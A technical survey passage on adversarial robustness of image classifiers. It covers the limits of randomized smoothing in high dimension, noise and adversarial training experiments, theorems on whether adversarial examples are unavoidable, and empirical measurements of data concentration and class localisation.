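Sutton and colleagues argue that methods of this kind, including the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues, are inefficient in high dimension. Random perturbations rarely cross a flat boundary, so a tester would need exponentially many draws to see even one error. They conclude that reliable detection or defence by such methods takes an exponentially large amount of computation.

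Smoothing normally fixes the noise's standard deviation σ per coordinate, so the noise's total length, about σ√n, grows with the dimension n. Certifying a radius of kσ at 99.9% confidence takes about 7/(1 − Φ(k)) draws that all give the same class, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This number grows roughly like e^(k²/2) and depends on n only through k. If the total length is instead fixed at δ, then σ is δ/√n and certifying a radius R requires k = R√n/δ, so the number of draws grows exponentially with n. Certifying a radius of 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions with noise of length 0.25 would take about 10²⁹ draws.

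If σ is fixed at 0.05, 16% of noisy copies cross a flat boundary at distance 0.05 in any dimension. In a typical run, 10,000 draws are therefore enough to certify a radius of about 0.048. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) raises a similar concern about smoothing. It quotes a theorem by Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. Under this theorem, the certified Euclidean radius in n dimensions is less than 5/√n times the radius of a ball containing slightly more than a share p of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius is about σ√n, so the limit is about 5σ, whatever the dimension. The theorem forces the certified radius to shrink as n grows only if the noise's length does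 not grow.

Keeping σ fixed still leaves some objections. The base classifier has to recognise images under noise vectors far longer than any attack it is meant to resist. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images help because they tolerate a larger σ before their content disappears. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it gives no protection to a product that runs the base network once per image, without noise and a vote. Sutton and colleagues are therefore right that the original network can show no errors in noise and still be vulnerable to attack, but their argument does not show that certifying a smoothed classifier takes exponentially many noise samples.

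Another response is to reduce the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies smoothing in a lower-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary but attacks work, so a change along a discarded direction has no effect. Sutton and colleagues also suggest that reducing the dimension may be necessary before training with noise becomes useful.

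### Why the maximum norm is harder

A Euclidean certificate of radius R also covers every perturbation whose maximum norm is at most R/√n. For a fixed σ, this guarantee shrinks as images get larger. In 2020, three groups studied whether a better choice of noise could prevent this, and their results were largely negative.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate changes that sum by about σ√n, while an attacker who adds r to every coordinate changes it by rn. An r of order σ/√n is therefore enough to overturn the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and no certificate based only on label frequencies under noise can rule out such a classifier.

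The bound holds for any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. With two classes and p = 99%, it limits the certified radius in the maximum norm to 7.07σ/√n, while Gaussian noise achieves 2.33σ/√n. Another distribution of this kind with the same σ can therefore improve on Gaussian noise by at most a factor of about three at this p.

Uniform noise can certify much less than Gaussian noise in high dimension. If each of n coordinates receives uniform noise between −b and b, the noisy copies fill a cube. After a small shift in every coordinate, the new cube barely overlaps the old one, and the base classifier can give different labels in the two parts that don't overlap. Kumar and colleagues show that the certified radius in the maximum norm is then below 2b/n, however large the majority in the vote. For b = 1 and n = 3,072, this is 0.00065,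 about a sixth of a brightness step. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation can certify 0.024 when p = 99%, about 37 times as much.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. They proved that to protect every base classifier against changes of up to r in each coordinate, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least the order of r√n in 99% of the coordinates. Since pixel values have a fixed range, such noise overwhelms the picture once n is large enough.

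We can calculate where this happens for Gaussian noise. Protection against a change of 8/255 in every coordinate requires a Euclidean radius of 1.7 at n = 3,072 and 12.2 at n = 150,528. Even if all 100,000 noisy draws give the same label, σ must be about 0.46 for the smaller image and 3.2 for the larger one, which is more than three times the range from black to white.

Yang, Duan and colleagues found a similar limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) for any smoothing method that uses only label statistics under random perturbations. In high dimension, such a method cannot achieve useful certified accuracy against changes whose maximum norm is of the order of 1/√n. The limit does not apply to methods that also examine the network's internal structure, but Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact methods of that kind had not worked on networks with more than about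 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes.

### Asking for safety from most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness uses the "stability with confidence" of Sutton and colleagues as a training goal. The classifier's output must stay the same under most perturbations, for instance 99% of those drawn uniformly from a ball, but not necessarily all. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats this as a way to balance average and worst-case performance.

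In the two-ball model, the classifier can meet this relaxed standard almost everywhere and still fail against an attacker. If ε = 0.05 and 99% of perturbations from a ball of radius 1 must leave the answer unchanged, a point passes when it is at least 2.33/√n from the boundary on the correct side. About 67% of points pass at n = 3,072. Practically all of them pass at n = 150,528, but a step of 0.06 toward the boundary still gives almost every point the wrong label.

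The relaxed, probabilistic standard is sensible for disturbances that nobody aims at the classifier, such as electrical noise in a camera. It would select the accurate two-ball classifier, whereas a designer who considers only attacks of length 0.1 would prefer one that always outputs 0. But the standard is the wrong measure of safety from an attacker. Stricter thresholds improve it only slowly, because noise that changes the answer once in a billion draws can still be several times as long as the shortest attack.

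Smoothing uses a classifier's robustness to random noise to guarantee robustness to small directed attacks. The smoothed classifier returns the base classifier's most common answer over noisy copies of the input. If most copies get the same answer, no sufficiently short perturbation of the input changes the smoothed answer.

### Training with random noise

Sutton and colleagues tried to push the boundary away from training images by adding noise to them. They used nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as bird and cat, and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. They added new noise each time an image appeared in training and none in testing. The noise was drawn uniformly from either a cube, with a largest change per coordinate of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, or a ball of radius 3.2, 16 or 32. Noise from the cube has a typical length of √(n/3) times the largest change. For these images √(n/3)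 is 32, so the three cubes match the three balls in typical noise length.

They attacked each image by computing the gradient once and trying 256 step lengths up to 5 along it. The table shows their test results averaged over the nine pairs. The attack rate is the share of correctly labelled images that the attack could turn into errors.

| Noise in training | Accuracy | Attack rate | Average length of successful attacks |
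|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Cube, 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Ball, 3.2 | 93% | 96% | 0.51 |
| Cube, 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| Ball, 16 | 88% | 93% | 0.87 |
| Cube, 1 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |
| Ball, 32 | 85% | 91% | 0.99 |

The shape of the noise made little difference. Weak noise barely reduced accuracy but made successful attacks much shorter. Strong noise made successful attacks about 10% longer than without noise and reduced accuracy by eight or nine percentage points. The 10% may overstate the gain in robustness. Sutton and colleagues point out that images already close to the boundary may now get a wrong label without any attack, which removes them from the average.

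The results varied somewhat between pairs. For ships and trucks, the largest cube reduced the attack rate from 78% to 62%, but accuracy fell from 96% to 75%. Over all nine pairs, the share of images that the network labelled correctly and the attack could not change fell from about 9% without noise to 8% with the largest cube.

The attack searches in only one direction, so it can miss shorter attacks when the gradient is unreliable. This may explain the odd result for weak noise. If noise made the gradient more reliable, the attack would find shorter steps even though the boundary had not moved closer. Sutton and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a stronger attack could settle the question.

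Ford and colleagues got a more favourable result. They trained larger networks and drew σ afresh for each image, between 0 and an upper limit such as 0.4, so the networks also saw nearly clean images. Noise training increased the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find, though less than training on attacks did. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because they used different networks, training and attacks. Neither supports relying on noise training alone as a defence.

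Accuracy under noise also doesn't carry over reliably to other disturbances. On ImageNet, training with noise of up to σ = 0.4 raised a network's accuracy under several strengths of Gaussian noise from 40% to 68%, but lowered its accuracy in artificial fog from 60% to 54%. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly when Ford and colleagues added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used published versions saved as JPEG files, even though a person can hardly see the difference.

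Training with noise is more useful when the classifier also uses noise to make predictions. A smoothed classifier combines a base network's answers on many noisy copies of an image into one prediction with a robustness guarantee, so the base network must recognise noisy images. Sutton and colleagues switched the noise off after training, so they did not test noise in both training and prediction.

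### Training on attacks

Adversarial training replaces random noise with attacks. At each step, the trainer searches, usually with PGD, for a perturbation within a permitted radius that makes the current network fail, then adjusts the network to label the altered image correctly. The trainer has to search again as the network changes, so each pass through the data takes considerably more computing than in ordinary training.

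The geometry explains why training on attacks can work better than training on noise. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of length 3.2 typically moves an image only about 0.06 towards or away from a flat boundary. If the boundary is 0.5 away, almost no noisy copies cross it, so training has almost no errors to correct. Noise of length 32 moves the image about 0.58 and crosses the boundary 19% of the time, but it also changes a typical colour value by more than half its range. An attack just over 0.5 long, aimed straight at the boundary, always crosses it and leaves the picture almost unchanged.

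In tests by Ford and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise training both increased the distance to the nearest error and the σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed. Adversarial training had the greater effect on the distance, and noise training had the greater effect on σ. However, the adversarially trained network classified 55% of images with severely altered contrast correctly, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

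Robey trained networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10, varying the weight given to robustness. At both sizes, a greater weight improved accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. In the two-ball model, accuracy under attacks of length ε cannot improve, because the flat boundary is already the best possible. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that ordinary training leaves boundaries closer to images than the data require.

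Adversarial training does not certify robustness. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was the only defence they knew of whose robustness a third party had confirmed, but that slightly larger perturbations could still defeat it. Measured robustness depends on which attacks the tester tries, so Robey also evaluates networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with repeated restarts. Even if all four fail on an image, a smaller or better-aimed perturbation may still succeed.

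## Deciding whether a theorem makes attacks unavoidable

The boundary of a deep network is hard to measure, so results that assume a flat or gently curved boundary may not apply. In 2018, several groups proved theorems that hold for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. These theorems make assumptions about the data instead, and a user has to check those assumptions before applying the theorems to a real system.

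### From a small error rate to nearby errors

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of the unit ball, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The wrong points could form one patch or millions of specks. Lévy's isoperimetric inequality covers every arrangement, because it shows that among all sets with any given share of the sphere, a cap grows least when extended by a fixed distance. A single cap around a pole would therefore keep the errors as far as possible from the other points.

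In high dimension, even that cap is close to nearly every point on the sphere. A cap covering 1% of the sphere begins at a height of about 2.33/√n, so every point between the equator and the cap is within about 2.33/√n of an error. At n = 3,072, that distance is 0.042. For any classifier with a 1% error rate, at least half of the points are within 0.042 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.084.

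The table shows how far from an error half of the points can be, at most, for lower error rates.

| Share of points the classifier gets wrong | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| 1 in a million | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.108 | 0.015 |

Better accuracy increases the distance very little. To double the distance from 0.042 to 0.084, a developer would have to reduce the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

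In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved this result for the average distance to an error, which is also about 2.33/√n for a 1% cap. Their proof sketch contains an extra factor of √2, which would raise the distance to 3.29/√n. The factor doesn't belong there, because near the equator a point's distance from the cap is the difference in height. The curve they checked by simulation doesn't include it.

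The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors at all.

### Errors too rare to find by sampling

Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point lies on. It can do this perfectly by comparing the point's distance from the centre with any number between 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

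They then searched for errors with gradient steps, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors in the finished networks.

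The theorem explains only part of this. If the network gets 1 in 10 million points of the inner sphere wrong, the theorem allows an average distance to the nearest error of up to 0.23, and more if errors are rarer. The network's errors were therefore closer than its accuracy required. But the researchers trained 60 networks, using three designs and training sets from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and wherever there were enough errors to measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the largest the theorem allows for that rate.

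One of the designs shows how a classifier can be almost always right and still have errors nearby. It rotates the input, multiplies each squared coordinate by a learned weight, adds the results and answers "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. This rule is right about every point if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, most of the weights were outside this range (325 according to the text, 394 according to a figure caption), yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread almost evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the total depends almost entirely on the average weight. An attacker can shift the length onto the coordinates with the largest weights and raise the total above 1.

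With an unlimited supply of training points, the same design learned all 500 weights correctly and made no errors on either sphere. Errors are therefore avoidable on this data set, and the theorem describes what follows if some remain. An attacker who may leave the sphere is harder to stop. Even if the boundary runs halfway between the two spheres, a step of just over 0.15 straight outwards from the inner sphere crosses it, although the points there belong to neither class.

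The sphere also looks the same in every direction, whereas real data such as MNIST digits vary far more in some directions than in others. This allowed Gilmer and colleagues to construct a set that contains 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from a random digit. For a network they trained, which had a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a random digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The error rate alone therefore can't explain why the errors were so close.

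### Errors in other concentrated spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the argument from the sphere to any space with a small concentration function. If a classifier's error rate is larger than α(b), the value of that function at distance b, more than half of the inputs are within b of an error.

To prove this, suppose that at least half of the probability lies more than b from every error. By the definition of α(b), all but at most α(b) of the probability lies within b of that half. The errors make up more than α(b), so at least one of them must lie within b of that half, which contradicts the assumption. The inputs within b of an error therefore make up more than half of the probability. All but at most α(b′) of the probability then lies within b′ of those inputs, and so within b + b′ of an error.

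This argument doesn't use the shape of the sets that grow least, so it works even where that shape is unknown, but its bounds are somewhat weaker. For a 1% error rate on the sphere at n = 3,072, it shows that half of the points lie within 0.055 of an error and 99% within 0.11. The corresponding distances using caps are 0.042 and 0.084.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list several spaces where the theorem applies, including the ball, the cube and the Gaussian. It also applies to any distribution with independent coordinates if distance is the number of coordinates changed. With 3,072 independent coordinates and a 1% error rate, an attacker can reach an error from at least half of the inputs by changing 128 of the coordinates, or about 4%. The result for independent coordinates does not cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

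As on the sphere, the classifier must already make some errors. These can be rare, because the distance needed to reach one from most inputs grows only as the square root of log(1/error rate). The error rate would have to fall exponentially with n to keep most inputs at least a fixed distance from every error.

### Theorems that need no errors

Some theorems apply even to a classifier that makes no errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) distinguishes these from theorems that derive attacks from existing errors. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example of the first kind, in which points in the northern hemisphere of a sphere belong to class A and points in the southern hemisphere belong to class B. A classifier that follows this rule is always right, yet almost every point is a short step from the equator, where the classifier's answer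 changes. The true label changes there too, so these steps are not attacks under the error-region definition.

Dohmatob also proves a general limit for two equally common classes. The proof pairs as many points of one class as possible with points of the other, each pair close enough for a permitted attack to turn one point into the other. If the pairs cover a share s of each class, every classifier gets at least s/2 of the inputs wrong under attack because, as in the two-ball model, it cannot be right about both points of a pair. Points on one of the two concentric spheres are at least 0.3 from points on the other, so shorter attacks allow no pairs, s is 0, and the theorem sets no limit.

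Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that needs no errors for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. (Dohmatob lists their work among the results that depend on errors, but this theorem does not.) It rests on two conditions:

- The classifier gives the label of the class in question to at most half of the cube's volume.
- The probability density of that class is nowhere more than U times the uniform density. U plays the same role as A in the two-ball model.

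Take a random image of the class. With probability at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

the classifier either mislabels it already or gives another label to some image within a Euclidean distance ε. For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%, whatever the dimension. The cube's diagonal has length √n, so the same step becomes smaller relative to the cube as n grows. A step of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 colour values changes each by 4.6 brightness steps. Over 150,528 values, it changes each by about two-thirds of a step.

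The proof maps Gaussian points to points of the cube by applying Φ to each coordinate. If z is a standard normal number, Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so a Gaussian step of length √(2π)·ε becomes a step of at most ε in the cube. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a set has at least half of the probability, at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) lies further than √(2π)·ε from it. A standard bound on the normal tail shows that this is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the rival labels hold at least half of the cube, the volume of points that are safe from attack is also at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε), and multiplying by U gives a bound on their probability.

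The printed theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, which would raise the 99.3% to 99.97%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that this is a typing error and the proof gives π. We can confirm that 2π is wrong by cutting the cube in half at right angles to its main diagonal. At n = 3,072, about 1 in 10 million points of the cube lie more than 1.5 beyond the cut on a given side. Under the printed formula, the proportion would be at most 1 in 13 million.

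### How the density limit weakens the cube theorem

When U = 1, images of the class are pure static, with every pixel value equally likely and independent of the others. This is not a realistic classification problem, because two such classes would have the same distribution of images and a classifier could only guess between them. If ten classes divide the cube equally without overlapping, U is at least 10, and the guarantee at ε = 1 drops to 93%.

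For real images, U can be enormous. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a class's images is restricted to 90% of its range, U is at least (1/0.9)^3,072, or about 10^140, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 10. If each value is restricted to half of its range, ε has to exceed 26. Two random points in the cube are typically only 22.6 apart, so the theorem then guarantees nothing about small perturbations.

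Shafahi and colleagues also used U to show that high dimension alone does not make attacks unavoidable. They proved that repeating each pixel of an MNIST digit in a b by b block multiplies by b both the length of the image and the length of attack that no classifier can avoid. The enlarged digits have far more dimensions, but their pixels are so strongly correlated that U rises enough to cancel the effect of the added dimensions.

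A classifier that may answer "don't know" can also avoid the guarantee, because it can keep its labelled regions small and far apart. An attacker could still push images out of those regions and make the classifier refuse to answer.

The formula holds for the maximum norm, but the values of ε of interest in that norm are far below 1. For a change of 8/255 per colour value, the formula gives a negative number even with U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version accounts for the fraction of the cube that the class's label covers. If the label covers one-thousandth of the cube and the class fills that region evenly, at least 23% of the class's images are vulnerable to a change of this size.

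No proof could give a much stronger bound for the maximum norm. Consider a classifier that classifies images by whether a single colour value is above or below ½. If a class's images are spread evenly over one half of the cube, changing that value by 8/255 can flip the classification of 6.3% of them, which matches the tighter bound. Changing the other 3,071 values doesn't help an attacker, because the classifier doesn't use them.

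### Images made by a generator

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube, so one may prefer a theorem about the process that creates the images. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that a generator turns a latent vector, a list of d independent standard normal numbers, into an image, as many image-generating networks do. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change to the latent vector makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, moving the latent vector by a distance s changes the image by at most L·s, for some constant L.

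Any classifier of the images also divides up the latent vectors, because each vector produces an image with some label. The latent vectors are Gaussian, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to this division, however irregular it is. If no label covers more than half of the images, at least 83% of images are within 2L of a generated image with a different label. The 83% comes from a simplified formula, and the full one gives 95% for two equally common labels and 99.5% for ten, so more labels make attacks easier.

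Whether 2L is small compared with an image's length depends on d, the number of coordinates in the latent vector, and not on the number of pixels. A large image can come from a latent vector with few coordinates. If we scale the images to have the same average length as the latent vectors, that length is about √d. For L = 1, the attack is then 2% of the average length when d = 10,000, but 20% when d = 100.

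Attacks in this theorem always end at another image that the generator can produce. Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier need not be much weaker against attacks that may end anywhere. Suppose we change the classifier so that it replaces any input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then labels that image. If a step of length r from a generated image changes the new classifier's answer, the nearest generated image is at most r from the altered input, and so at most 2r from the original. The shortest unrestricted attack on the new classifier is therefore at least half as long as the shortest attack that stays among generated images.

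The theorem also covers attacks that work on two classifiers at once, which the two-ball model could not address. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of the images, then for at least 79% of images, a single perturbation of length 2L or less changes both classifiers' answers. The theorem guarantees only that such a perturbation exists, which is weaker than the transfer seen in practice. An attacker who computes a perturbation on the first classifier may find a different one that fails on the second.

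The strongest reason to doubt that the theorem makes attacks unavoidable is that it applies to people too. A person who sorts generated images into classes is a classifier, so small changes must alter the person's answers. Fawzi and colleagues accept this, but add that if human vision does resist small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a long latent vector. Because the theorem uses the prediction-change definition, the attacks it covers include steps that turn a picture of one thing into a genuine picture of another.

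### Checking the assumptions

The table lists what someone must verify before using each theorem.

| Theorem | Definition of attack | Space that errors or rival labels take up | Spread of the data | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Error region | Errors cover a known, non-zero share of the sphere | Even over a sphere | Euclidean |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Error region | Error rate above the concentration function at the attack's length | Any distribution with a small concentration function | The one used for the concentration function |
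| Shafahi and colleagues | Corrupted instance | Rival labels cover at least half of the cube | Density at most U times uniform, with U not too large | Euclidean; weak for the maximum norm |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Prediction change | No label covers more than half of the generated images | Smooth generator with a long latent vector | Any in which the generator is smooth |

Suppose a developer's network mislabels 5% of photographs. The sphere theorem doesn't apply, because photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere. The developer would need the concentration function of photographs to use the theorem about concentrated spaces, and a value of U to use the cube theorem. The generator theorem requires a smooth generator whose images at least approximately match the photographs. Shafahi and colleagues consider it impossible to know the exact distribution of real images. They call the question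 of whether attacks are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer also depends on the norm and on the attacker's strength.

If an assumption fails, the theorem no longer proves that attacks exist, but the network may still be vulnerable. If all the assumptions hold, the developer should still compare the attack length the theorem guarantees with the smallest change people would notice, because the theorem may guarantee only attacks large enough to see.

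### Existence without a method

These theorems prove that a nearby point with another label exists, but they don't show how to find it. In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues record no attack algorithm for the results on spheres, cubes and generated images, but the two-ball model comes with one. Shafahi and colleagues mention that finding an attack could be too hard computationally even when one must exist. That would protect a system only until someone found a better search method.

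The theorems also don't predict what random noise will do. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 1% of the sphere at n = 3,072. The first has all its errors in one cap. The cap is 0.042 from a point on the equator, but a random step of length 0.25 along the surface from that point lands in the cap less than once in 10^20 tries. The second has its errors in many tiny specks scattered evenly over the sphere, and the same random step lands on a speck about once in 100 tries. Both classifiers satisfy the theorem, and in both at least half of the points are within 0.042 of an error, but a noise test with 2,000 draws would find errors only in the second.

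## Checking whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

The theorems about unavoidable attacks rely on two conditions, which researchers have tested on collections of real images. One is that the data are concentrated, so that any sizeable set of errors lies close to most images. The other is that each class spreads over a reasonable share of the space. Real images have met neither condition in the tests so far, yet networks trained on them are still easy to attack.

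### Estimating concentration from samples

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of images wrong and an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 8/255. Of all the sets that contain 5% of the images, we look for the one that grows least when we add every image from which an attack could reach it. If even that set grows to cover most images, every classifier with a 5% error rate is vulnerable. If it grows only to 6%, concentration does not rule out a classifier that labels 94% of images correctly under attack.

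Nobody can search all possible sets, but any single set gives an upper limit on the smallest possible growth. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) builds its sets from boxes for attacks measured by the maximum norm, and from balls for the Euclidean norm. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses a simpler set, the half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The formula for the distance to a flat boundary then shows exactly which images an attack can push across it.

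Their search has four steps:

1. Compute the principal components of half of the images. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them.
2. Use each component as a list of weights, and also try raising its entries to various powers, which changes how much the weights depend on a few pixels.
3. For each list of weights, place the boundary so that 5% of the images lie beyond it, and count how many others an attack could push across.
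4. Keep the half-space with the lowest count and measure its growth on the other half of the images.

Expanding a half-space by the size of an attack adds few images if the images vary much more in the direction of expansion than the attack can move them. For example, suppose a classifier fails only on the brightest 5% of photographs. Raising every colour value by 8/255 increases average brightness by about 3% of its range, so an attacker can cause errors only on photographs that were already almost that bright.

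Prescott and colleagues checked the method on Gaussian data with 784 coordinates and a standard deviation of 1, where the right answer is known. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1, a set containing 5% of the data must grow to contain at least 26.0%. Their half-spaces grew to 26.4%, while the sets found by the earlier method grew to 89.8%. The earlier method can therefore make data look much more concentrated than they are.

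The table shows their results for real images. Each of the last two columns gives the share of images that lie in the error set or within reach of it.

| Images | Error rate | Change per coordinate | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
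| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Concentration therefore allows a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 5% error rate to classify 93.7% of images correctly under attacks of size 8/255. Real networks do much worse. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports accuracies of 0% for an ordinary network and 71% for one of the most robust networks on RobustBench, a public ranking. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main reason current classifiers are vulnerable, at least on the image collections they tested.

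The conclusion is sound for the mechanism they tested, in which a small error rate forces errors to be near most images. It doesn't provide a robust classifier, because the classifier behind the 93.7% gives the true label everywhere except in one half-space, and nobody has a program that computes the true label. Prescott and colleagues also used the error-region definition, under which a step that changes the true class is not an attack, so their estimate doesn't show whether the classes themselves are close together. This probably matters little for changes as small as 8/255.

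### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked which distributions of data allow a robust classifier to exist. Their answer depends on localisation. A class is localised if almost all of its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most C·e^(−nε), for some constant C. (They call such a class "concentrated", but that is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which is a different property.)

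If the data are scaled to fit inside the n-dimensional unit ball and a classifier gets at most a share δ of inputs wrong under attacks of length ε, then for at least one class, some region contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability but has a volume of at most C·e^(−nε). Here C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

To prove this, they consider the core of the classifier's region for the class, the points more than ε inside it. Only points in the core are safe from attack. If we surround every point of the core with a ball of radius ε, the enlarged set still fits inside the region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the nth root of the enlarged set's volume is at least the sum of the nth roots of the volumes of the core and one such ball. The core therefore has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. For ε = 0.05 and n = 3,072, that is less than one part in 10^68.

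This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Pal and colleagues assume that all the data are at least ε from the surface of the unit ball. By the scaling rule, the smaller ball that contains the data has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the unit ball's volume, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem also shows that the core is an equally small fraction of the classifier's own region. If ten labels divide the ball equally, this strengthens the result only by a factor of ten.

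Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Each class must have a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of another class's region. A classifier then exists that gets at most δ + γ of the inputs wrong under attacks of length ε. It assigns a class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, unless the point is also within ε of another class's region. If an image lies in its own class's region and more than 2ε from every other region, a step of length ε leaves it within ε of its own region and more than ε from the others, so it is still labelled correctly.

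One of their examples uses the surface of the unit ball, with distances measured along the surface. Members of the first class lie at distances from a fixed point P that are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The two classes are equally common.

Pal and colleagues place a flat boundary at the edge of the first class, 0.1 from P. A step of 0.01 then changes the answer for the outermost tenth of the first class, or 5% of all the data. It changes almost no answers in the second class, because hardly any of its points are that close to P.

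Moving the boundary out to 0.8 from P makes the classifier much more robust. Every member of the first class is then at least 0.7 from the boundary, and points of the second class are vulnerable to a step of 0.7 only if they lie within 1.5 of P. At n = 3,072, only about 0.004% of them are that close, since nearly all lie near the equator perpendicular to the direction of P, at a distance of about 1.57. The same crowding near an equator put almost every point within reach of an attack in the two-ball model, but here it keeps the second class away from the boundary because the first class lies at the pole.

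Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere is consistent with this example. The theorem depends on the highest density of a class, and the first class has unlimited density at P, so the theorem does not guarantee that attacks exist.

Pal and colleagues also showed how a classifier can use the structure of its data when each class lies near its own low-dimensional flat subspace. Their classifier approximates an input as a combination of a few training images and takes a vote among those images' labels. It certifies a region with flat sides that can extend much further in some directions than in others, whereas randomised smoothing certifies a ball. On MNIST, they found perturbations that fool a smoothed network but that their classifier provably resists. Smoothing also covers some perturbations that their certificate does not. They acknowledge that real image collections may not have this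 flat structure.

### How much space an image class takes up

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three collections. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one. The researchers shrank the pictures to several sizes to vary n without changing what the pictures show.

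They fitted a box around the images of each class, aligning its sides with the principal components. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they defined the localisation rate λ as minus the natural logarithm of the box's volume, divided by n, so the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ). The table gives the average λ over the classes in each collection, and the last column gives λ for a box around the whole collection.

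| Collection | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | Whole collection, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

For the seeds, the typical side of a class's box falls from 0.45 to 0.05 as the resolution rises. The box around all the seed photographs is also small, with a typical side of 0.10. Most of the measured localisation therefore comes from what the pictures in a collection share, not from differences between classes.

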